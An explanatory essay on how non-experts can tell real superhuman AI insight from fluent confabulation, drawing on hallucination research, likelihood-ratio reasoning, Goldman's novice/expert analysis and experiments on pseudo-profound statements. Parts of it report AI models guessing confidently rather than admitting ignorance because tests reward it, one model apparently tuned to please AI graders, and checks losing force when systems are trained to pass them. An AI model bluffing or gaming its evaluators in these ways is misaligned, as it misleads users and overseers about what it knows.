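# Telling genuine superhuman insight from empty profundity in AI advice

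## What it means to check a claim beyond your own understanding

An AI system that outperforms people in some field may give correct advice that the person receiving it cannot understand. A language model may also give empty advice in the same vocabulary and with the same confidence. The two can look identical to a reader without the relevant expertise. To decide whether to act on such advice, that reader needs a way to tell them apart that does not depend on understanding the advice.

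*Superhuman insight* here means a true and informative claim that its human readers could not have reached and cannot verify by following the reasoning. *Confabulated profundity* means text that sounds deep or expert but that a system produced without tracking whether it is true or means anything definite. The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it refers to patients with damaged memories filling the gaps with invented recollections that they sincerely believe. In an AI system, it means a fluent but invented account of facts or reasons, and it does not require an intent to deceive. The account may still be true by luck. An AI may also be right that a remedy works but have invented the reason why.

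How a reader can check a claim depends on what they can understand and observe. An engineer who can redo a calculation makes a *direct check*: they follow the reasoning and evidence themselves, so it hardly matters who supplied them. A patient who knows no pharmacology cannot check a prescription this way, but can observe some of its consequences, such as whether the fever goes down. Sometimes the reader cannot check the consequences either, because they arrive decades later or because nobody can separate them from the effects of other causes. The reader can then only judge the source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem for laypeople facing rival human experts. Testing consequences and judging sources are both *indirect checks*, since they examine something other than the reasoning.

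How well people can check a chess engine depends on whether they are judging whole games or single moves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can test an engine over whole games because anyone can see who won. They cannot tell whether a particular move was a mistake, because they lack the *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the engine. An excellent record is therefore evidence about the engine, and only indirectly about any single move.

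### Why language models produce fluent false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns how probable different strings of text are. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of generating valid statements with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly. If half the statements to be sorted are valid and half are random errors, then

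error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. The ratio is also small for many kinds of fact. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Correct birthdays are hard to tell from wrong ones because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday that appeared too rarely in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text was true.

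Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Students bluff in written exams for the same reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, which also discourages models from admitting uncertainty.

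*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. But a false answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Dickson's *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Google Research and the Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, yet fail to recall a third without extra reasoning.

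Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the testing firm's AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that models answer in their own words and without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

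A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. A reader who already has an answer needs to know what share of the answers given were wrong, which can be estimated from the published figures. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate means it got about 5% wrong, or roughly one in fourteen of the answers it gave. For Claude Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones) and a rate of 50% imply about 65% right and 17% wrong, or one in five of its answers. A model that knows more may still guess, as GPT-6.2 Astra did despite answering a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. All of these questions also have known answers, whereas advice beyond the reader's understanding has no known answer to check it against.

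### Four indirect checks

Suppose a water authority gives an AI ten years of records from its pumps and pipes. The AI replies that starting and stopping the pumps in a certain order overnight causes many of the pipe bursts. It supports this with a twelve-page explanation. The authority's engineers can find no error in it, but none of them can understand it.

The authority could ask the AI for forecasts. Before winter, the AI lists the districts where pipes will burst most often under the current schedule, someone locks the list away, and in spring the engineers compare it with the repair log. This tests *predictive success*, which is whether forecasts drawn from the claim, or made by its source, come true. The test is of little use without a rival forecast, because old iron pipes burst every winter and a list based only on the pipes' age would also score well.

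The authority could also use *downstream verification*, which means acting on the advice, or testing the product it leads to, and seeing whether it works. It could change the schedule in half of its districts, chosen at random, and count the bursts in both halves. A clear fall in bursts would be a good reason to keep the new schedule. It would be weaker evidence for the explanation in the AI's twelve pages, because the new schedule might simply run the pipes at lower pressure, which would reduce bursts even if the explanation were wrong.

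Both of these take months. In an afternoon, though, the engineers could give the same records to models from other companies, without showing them the first answer, and see whether they find the same pattern. How strongly such *cross-model agreement* supports the pattern depends on *conditional independence*, meaning that an error by one model doesn't make the others more likely to err. Models trained on the same hydraulics textbooks may all have learned the same mistake.

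The engineers could also ask the original model the same question in different words, with the pumps renumbered. This tests *paraphrase consistency*, which means that one model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. If two answers to equivalent questions conflict, at least one must be wrong, though the conflict does not show which, as Fluri and colleagues explain. Consistent answers prove far less, since a model can keep repeating the same error. Inconsistent answers also don't prove that a model has no understanding of the subject. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related prompts. The top five models succeeded on 96–98% of single attempts, but on average they got all four prompts right in only 85.8% of the groups.

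Whether checking for agreement and rewording the question will expose a confabulation depends on the kind of error behind it. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three wrong dates. Comparing the answers would have revealed the problem in both cases. But when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other models did similarly badly. Guesses about arbitrary facts vary, while errors with a systematic cause tend to recur, and an invented theory of pipe bursts could be either kind of error.

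Another method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The aim is to narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check directly.

### How much a passed check is worth

Each of these checks will pass some empty claims and reject some genuine insights. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly passing a check suggests that a claim is a genuine insight. It is the rate at which genuine insights pass, divided by the rate at which empty claims pass. If the ratio is 1, a pass provides no evidence either way, even if the people running the check find it demanding.

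Suppose the water authority gives the AI's claim a 20% chance of being an insight before checking it. Of 100 such claims, 20 would be insights and 80 would be empty. If 90% of insights and 60% of empty claims pass the check, 18 insights and 48 empty claims get through, so a claim that passes has an 18 in 66 chance of being an insight, or about 27%. If only 5% of empty claims pass, 18 insights and 4 empty claims get through, and the chance is 18 in 22, or about 82%.

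| Insights that pass | Empty claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of insight after a pass | Chance of insight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% | 3% |

Insights pass both checks equally often, so the checks differ only in how often empty claims pass. Showing that true claims pass a check therefore establishes little until someone also measures how often empty ones do. The lenient check is still fairly useful for filtering out empty claims, since failing it lowers the chance that a claim is an insight from 20% to 6%, but passing it is poor confirmation that a claim is an insight.

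The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the strict check turns 1 to 4 into 18 to 4. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the authority had started at 1%, which may be more realistic for a startling claim from an untried source, passing the strict check would have raised the probability only to about 15%. Ratios from several checks also multiply if the checks are conditionally independent, so it would take about seven such passes at 1.5 to equal one at 18. Later passes add nothing if the same empty claims get through every time.

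### Why checks lose force

A check's likelihood ratio applies to the systems and claims it was measured on. It falls when developers train a system to pass the check, or when users keep only the answers that pass, because empty claims then get through more often.

Selection alone can greatly weaken a check. Suppose an AI drafts twenty different false explanations of the pipe bursts, and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting the past repair records. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the engineers see only the one that fits, the strict check's ratio falls from 18 to about 1.6 at best, and a pass raises the 20% chance to about 28%. The effect is the same whether the AI discarded the other nineteen or an engineer did, by asking again until an answer looked right.

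Training works on the same principle, over many more attempts. It strengthens whatever made a pass more likely, so if a bluff passes as easily as a sound answer, training doesn't favour the sound answer. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, the exam-style tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise were supposed to measure knowledge but ended up rewarding guesses. They propose changing how the main tests are scored. Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards this, and now gives the hallucination rate a 5% weight in its overall index, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions. AI graders are a more recent target. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which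 may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training against such graders.

Some of the four checks are easier to game than others. Developers can train a model to answer reworded questions identically without making any of its answers truer, and models that learn from one another's output will come to agree whether or not they are right. Forecasts of next winter's bursts are harder to game, because whether a pipe bursts doesn't depend on how the explanation reads. But an AI that submits twenty lists of predicted bursts can still point to the best one in spring, so the authority has to decide before winter which list will count.

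## Philosophers on how a layperson can judge an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem, and most recent work on it responds to the American philosophers John Hardwig and Alvin Goldman.

### Is trust in experts blind?

Most people who believe in relativity have never examined the evidence for it, and many couldn't follow it if they tried. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, counts himself among them: he could not master first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support the theory. He still considers his belief rational because he has good reason to think that physicists did the necessary research and so have good reasons for what they say. He argues that a person who refused to rely on anyone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

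The difficulty is telling who has done the research. Hardwig thinks a layperson who asks the right questions can catch only the more obvious quacks. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but is then relying on more experts. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called this kind of trust blind.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to calling trust in an expert "blind" because the word seems to rule out any rational justification for it. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Even before looking at the traffic, the listener has an excellent reason to stop believing the descriptions. Facts about a speaker can therefore justify or undermine trust, and a listener can often discover them without knowing the subject.

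Hardwig and Goldman disagree less than the word "blind" suggests, since both accept that a layperson can have reasons for thinking that an expert has good reasons. They differ over how many such reasons a layperson can gather without relying on other experts. Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and lacks the time or ability to become an expert. He lists five sources of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

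### What a layperson can learn from an argument

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if the novice can find out whether it is true, and *esoteric* if only someone with the expertise can. In the water authority's twelve-page explanation, the hour the pumps start would be exoteric, because anyone can look it up in the log. A claim about how pressure waves add up at the pipe joints might be esoteric even for the engineers. Some esoteric statements use words the novice doesn't know, while others are clear but the novice can't test them.

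Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely get what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*, which requires good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking they support the conclusion. *Indirect argumentative justification* comes from watching how the expert argues. Suppose one expert answers all the evidence the other offers but gets no answers in return. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but can see who gave them, and infers that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore probably right.

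Either inference can fail. Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Industries that want to dispute a scientific finding can hire such debaters. Watching an argument may therefore expose someone who doesn't know the subject at all, but it does little to help a layperson tell an expert from a skilled imitator.

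### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose that a second expert agrees with the first. Goldman used probabilities to work out when this should make a novice more confident. Call the claim H, and write X for "the first expert believes H" and Y for "the second expert believes H". The likelihood ratio for the first expert's opinion alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

where P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. For both opinions together, the ratio is

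P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

The probability that both believe H equals the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does *given that the first does*. The ratio for both therefore splits into two factors:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand factor is the ratio for the first expert alone, so the right-hand factor is what the second expert adds. It exceeds 1 only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

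Goldman applies this to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower agrees with the guru with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand factor is 1/1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru may be. The same is true of a colleague who repeats 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of his false ones, since 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

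Suppose an expert accepts 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, a ratio of 3. If a claim starts at even odds, the expert's acceptance raises its probability to 75%. The table shows the probability after a second person also agrees.

| Second person | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Factor added | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 75% |
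| Copies four opinions in five | 80% | 80% | 1 | 75% |
| Partly independent expert | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Conditionally independent expert | 75% | 25% | 3 | 90% |

The follower agrees with the expert most often but adds the least evidence, so counting supporters can mislead. If the expert and a hundred followers accept the claim, while two conditionally independent experts of the same quality reject it, the odds that it is true are 3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance.

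To use this result, a novice needs some idea of how the second expert reached the conclusion. Goldman describes two ways that would help, because in both the second expert could have noticed a mistake. The second expert may have worked separately, as when two laboratories run their own experiments. Or the second expert may have examined the first expert's reasons for objections the first had missed, and found that none succeeded.

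The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent of each other until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share a teacher, a textbook or some other influence, even if they have never influenced each other. Levy adds that some dependence is healthy. Scientists rely on co-authors whose work they couldn't repeat, and on theories from other fields. The acceptable amount of reliance varies by field, and Levy thinks only people in the field can judge it.

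Opinions can also fail to be independent when nobody has copied anybody. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one by its head movements and one by its strut, each 90% reliable. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken female, while millions use the second and judge it male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should be about equally confident in either answer, because once one user of a method has spoken, the onlooker can predict what the rest will say. Barnett proposes that, in general, an opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the earlier opinion could have predicted it with certainty.

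### Followers who choose whom to follow

Goldman also stated a general principle that when several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, a novice should give weight to only one of them. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that this is not always true, because many followers choose whom to follow and may choose well. In Coady's example, sensible people repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know the meteorologist's record (retold by Alves and Posselt in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*). They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability Coady calls *meta-expertise*. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their choice of those colleagues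 over the dissenters would be evidence for that view.

A small calculation illustrates the objection. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. If cold and mild days are equally common and the forecaster predicts cold, the chance of a cold day is 70%. Now suppose a neighbour who knows nothing about weather, but has watched forecasters for years, repeats the predictions of 80% of the good ones and 20% of the guessers. If the neighbour repeats this prediction, the chance of a cold day rises to 82%.

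Coady is right that a follower's opinion can count, since the neighbour never looked at the sky. But Goldman's formula gives the same result. The neighbour repeats 59% of the correct predictions of cold and only 30% of the incorrect ones, because more of the correct ones come from good forecasters. The follower is discriminating between forecasters rather than between individual forecasts. The example therefore refutes only the broader principle. The neighbour's opinion adds nothing for a listener who already knows that the forecaster is good, and a second neighbour who simply copies the first adds nothing either.

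### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental, so a degree is worth no more than the examiners' own expertise. Credentials are easy to look up and expose many impostors. Levy points out that they help less in lasting disputes, because each side can produce well-qualified people. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns to cast doubt on established science.

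A novice can often find out who is paying an expert. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader needs no knowledge of cancer to take this difference into account. But Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, since every expert the novice might consult would share them. Levy adds that both sides in a dispute usually have something to gain. For example, climate scientists need grants, as those who deny climate change often point out. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but doubts that a novice could tell this without expert help.

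### Eclipses and track records

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best source of evidence for a novice. But checking how often the expert has been right seems to require knowing the correct answers, which a novice by definition doesn't know.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can conclude that the astronomer has some source of knowledge they lack, even if they don't understand what it is.

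Similarly, a novice may have no idea which part of an air conditioner has failed, but can feel cold air once somebody fixes it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were many ways to be wrong. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so one whose patients keep recovering faster than untreated people is probably not guessing. A record of correct yes-or-no answers would have to be much longer to be as convincing.

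This makes track records different from the other four sources. A novice can learn something about an expert from an argument, a degree or a colleague's agreement, but needs further grounds for connecting it with the truth. With a predicted eclipse, the novice can see whether the expert was right. A track record can also support the other sources, since experts with a proven record can train successors and vouch for colleagues. But it is only indirect evidence about the expert's next answer, as with the chess engine's moves.

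In practice, track records are often hard to get and interpret. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot investigate the expert witnesses independently. Huang notes in *Track Records* that the best scientists may have worse records because they attempt harder problems, and that experts may publicise only some of their beliefs. In Levy's example, a driver whose mechanic replaces the brake pads can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. With larger questions, people dispute what counts as success. COVID-19 lockdowns probably prevented deaths from the disease and probably caused economic and psychological harm, and experts still disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

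Even perfect records can cause problems if everyone uses them. Huang built a simulation in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rank each other by record but form their beliefs from their own tosses. In the other, they also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate, and a scientist's popularity in it was a poorer guide to whether they were right, because the group had settled too early on the views of a few people. This problem arises when experts follow the same records as the public, which makes their opinions less independent. A patient comparing two surgeons doesn't face it, because the patient's choice has no effect on either surgeon's skill.

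### Can a novice apply these tests at all?

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources indicate expertise and that people already use them. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) similarly reports psychological findings that people pay attention to a speaker's past performance, to majority opinion and to whether the speaker has a motive to be careful, although some groups systematically depart from this pattern.

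Levy argues that the tests can't help someone who already trusts the wrong sources. An expert who judges a field they don't know is "trespassing", and philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. A novice who decides whether a consensus is too uniform, or whether a grant has distorted a result, is doing the same thing with less training. Levy thinks people actually extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ, while someone who distrusts those universities will check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. Levy therefore puts little faith in advice to novices and would rather change their surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise.

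This is a strong objection to relying on credentials, agreement or interests in a long-running dispute, because weighing them means judging how a field works. It has less force against the eclipse example, because anyone can see the sky go dark without having a view about astronomers. Levy answers that easily read records settle disputes quickly, so records don't help with the disputes that remain: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That may be true of climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but it doesn't follow for a new adviser whose predictions nobody has yet compared with the outcomes.

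### When the expert is an AI

Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of easily observed success or failure. A novice who doesn't understand it can still tell when it breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This test detects malfunctions but would miss confabulated profundity, which is neither silent nor obviously nonsense.

Arguments are the source of evidence that weakens most when the adviser is an AI. A person's quick, smooth answers to difficult objections are some evidence of expertise, because most people need years of study to give them. A language model is just as fluent when it has invented the claim. The reader can test how much evidence this fluency provides by opening a new session and asking the model to defend the opposite conclusion. If the second defence is as impressive as the first, impressiveness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is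 almost no evidence that either conclusion is true.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from AI models. A thousand sessions with one model are much like Barnett's millions of people using one method. Models from different companies have been trained on some of the same texts, which are the kind of common influence Goldman had in mind when he answered Pollock. Researchers can measure how often different models err together, and the water authority could make a rough measurement of its own by showing a second model several explanations of the pipe bursts that the authority knows are false. If the second model endorses these as readily as the original explanation, its endorsement adds no evidence for the original.

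Credentials are weaker evidence of expertise for an AI than for a person, because an examination designed for people tests only a sample of what a candidate knows. Someone who passes a medical examination has usually also spent years with patients, whereas an AI that passes has shown only that it can answer such questions, and its developer may have trained it to do so. Conflicts of interest are no easier to judge. A model isn't paid for its advice, but its developer profits when users like its answers, and training that rewards pleasing answers can bias a model without anyone intending it. Competing developers have the same incentive, so switching to another model may not remove the bias.

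Track records, by contrast, can be much better evidence about an AI than about any human expert. Goldman's juror can't question a witness on a thousand other cases, but the water authority can ask an AI about a thousand stretches of pipe and dig up a random sample to check. The authority picks the questions, so the AI can't build a reputation by choosing easy ones or publicising only its successes. The authority can also ask for the same explanation in several new sessions and see whether the details change. This test could hardly work on a human witness, who remembers earlier testimony and can keep a story straight, whereas a model with no access to its earlier answers has to produce the explanation again.

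Such a record has to cover the right system and the right kind of question. Developers replace their models often, and a new version may do worse at something the old one did well. Questions with published answers may test only what the model remembers from training.

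## Experiments on people rating impressive but empty statements

A reader who has no track record for an AI may judge its answer by how deep it sounds. Psychologists have tested how reliable this impression is by asking people to rate statements and explanations that the researchers knew were empty.

### Random sentences that sound profound

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from two websites that generate them at random. One site shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a best-selling author on healing and spirituality, into grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other does the same with a list of New Age vocabulary. Pennycook and colleagues take their definition of "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech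 meant to impress without concern for the truth. The random sentences are an extreme case of confabulated profundity, because their grammar makes them seem meaningful although nobody meant anything by them.

Participants thought about what each sentence might mean, then rated it from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), with 2 meaning "somewhat" and 3 "fairly" profound. The first study used Canadian undergraduates, and the other three used American adults recruited online. Later studies added real tweets by Chopra chosen for their vagueness, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

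| Average rating | Study 1 (279 people) | Study 2 (187) | Study 3 (114) | Study 4 (232) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 2.6 | 2.46 | 2.72 (with the tweets) | 2.29 |
| Vague tweets by Chopra | – | 2.77 | – | – |
| Motivational quotations | – | – | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane statements | – | – | 1.44 | – |

In the first study, 27% of the students gave the random sentences an average rating above 3. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that participants had largely failed to notice that the sentences were empty. That may be too harsh, because participants could reject a sentence only by rating it 1, so anyone who was merely unsure raised the average.

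These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a feeling of depth is as a check. Suppose a set of statements passes if a participant's average rating for it is above 3. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 58% of participants in the fourth study would have passed the quotations and 19% the random sentences, a likelihood ratio of about 3. In the third study the figures would be 53% and 38%, a ratio of only 1.4. The ratio for a single statement would probably be lower, since averaging over ten or twenty statements removes much of the noise.

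People who found the random sentences profound tended to score lower on verbal intelligence (a correlation of −0.37 in the first study) and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). They were also more likely to believe in the paranormal. But some people give high ratings in general. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants found even the mundane statements at least somewhat profound. To account for this, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the empty statements from their rating of the quotations. The results are modest evidence that people who reason well are better at telling the two apart. Those who did better on reasoning problems showed a larger gap in the third study (a correlation of 0.23), but in the fourth the correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, though it reached 0.19 among participants who didn't know of Chopra.

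A statement can also seem insightful because it is vague enough to fit anyone. Pennycook and colleagues describe an experiment that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. Forer gave students a personality test and, a week later, handed each what looked like a personal profile. All the profiles were identical, and their 13 statements came from an astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of them as accurate. The water authority could check for this problem by giving the AI another city's pump records. If the AI gives much the same explanation even though that city's bursts follow a different pattern, it probably based little of the explanation on the records.

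### Brain science that explains nothing

Advice from an AI usually looks more like a technical explanation than a spiritual saying. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested whether technical language could make a bad explanation seem better. Participants read about findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe "known to be involved in self-knowledge", which doesn't explain why it happens.

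*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of Weisberg and colleagues, who tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

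Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people, from school pupils to professors of neuroscience. Again, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But on a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap was not significantly wider among experts. Some experienced academics rated empty explanations 2 or 3. Expertise helped people discount irrelevant facts from their own field, but the study found no clear sign that it helped them notice when an explanation was missing.

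The results also depend on which finding is being explained. In a classroom experiment that Väth and colleagues ran with 887 students between 2008 and 2022, the good explanation was rated highest when it contained no neuroscience. But the experiment used only one finding, the curse of knowledge, and in the online study ratings varied about as much among the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations.

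Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants in total. Adding neuroscience had a small average effect, raising ratings by 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If one person rated an explanation with neuroscience and another rated it without, the version with neuroscience would get the higher rating about 57% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight negative effect (−0.22) to a large positive one (0.72). Neuroscience had more effect on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found a claim or on mock jurors' verdicts.

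In a related study, the psychologists McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, failed to reproduce this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Weisberg and colleagues had used only text, and Bennett and McLaughlin found that text has a stronger effect than images.

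In an experiment with 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that participants also judged longer explanations more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not account for the effect of neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. A language model can easily supply length, labels and technical detail, so the twelve pages of the pump explanation are no reason to believe it.

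### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) ran a similar test with mathematics. He showed 200 Americans with a master's degree or doctorate two published abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

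| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Experience of reading research gave no protection, as the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that training in mathematics protected the scientists, but he did not test this.

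A neuroscientist can recognise irrelevant brain science, and a mathematician can recognise a misplaced equation. If knowledge of the subject is what protects people from being impressed by empty statements, nobody would have that protection against a claim beyond human understanding, because even the best expert would be judging it as a novice.

### When obscurity comes from a trusted source

Readers usually treat obscure writing as a fault, but the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that they make an exception for intellectual gurus, and often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In his account, a reader who trusts an author assumes that a difficult passage is worth the effort. If it still makes no sense, the reader may blame themselves or conclude that the idea is too deep for plain words. Sperber argues that admiration can then grow out of proportion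 in a group, because each admirer's praise gives the next reader a reason to try harder and think better of the guru. This can happen even if, as in Goldman's example, the followers would have agreed with anything the guru said.

Pennycook and colleagues told participants only that the statements came from "relevant websites", so they did not test whether a statement seems deeper when it is attributed to a guru. Their experiment shows that a sentence can seem fairly deep without that attribution. They do cite a 2012 study by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, which found that people think better of a poem when they believe a prestigious author wrote it.

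Looking for meaning in a vague text can also be reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may naturally assume a sentence in a psychology study is supposed to mean something. Outside the laboratory, a student who can't follow a page of a respected physics textbook is usually right to assume it makes sense.

How far this charity should go depends on the source's record. Suppose 95% of a source's statements are sound, and 20% of its sound statements and 60% of its empty ones are obscure. Of 100 statements, 19 are sound and obscure and 3 are empty and obscure, so an obscure statement has about an 86% chance of being sound (19 in 22). The reader should still trust it, but less than before noticing the obscurity. Here the source's good record justifies the charity, whereas readers of Sperber's gurus mistakenly count the obscurity itself in the gurus' favour.

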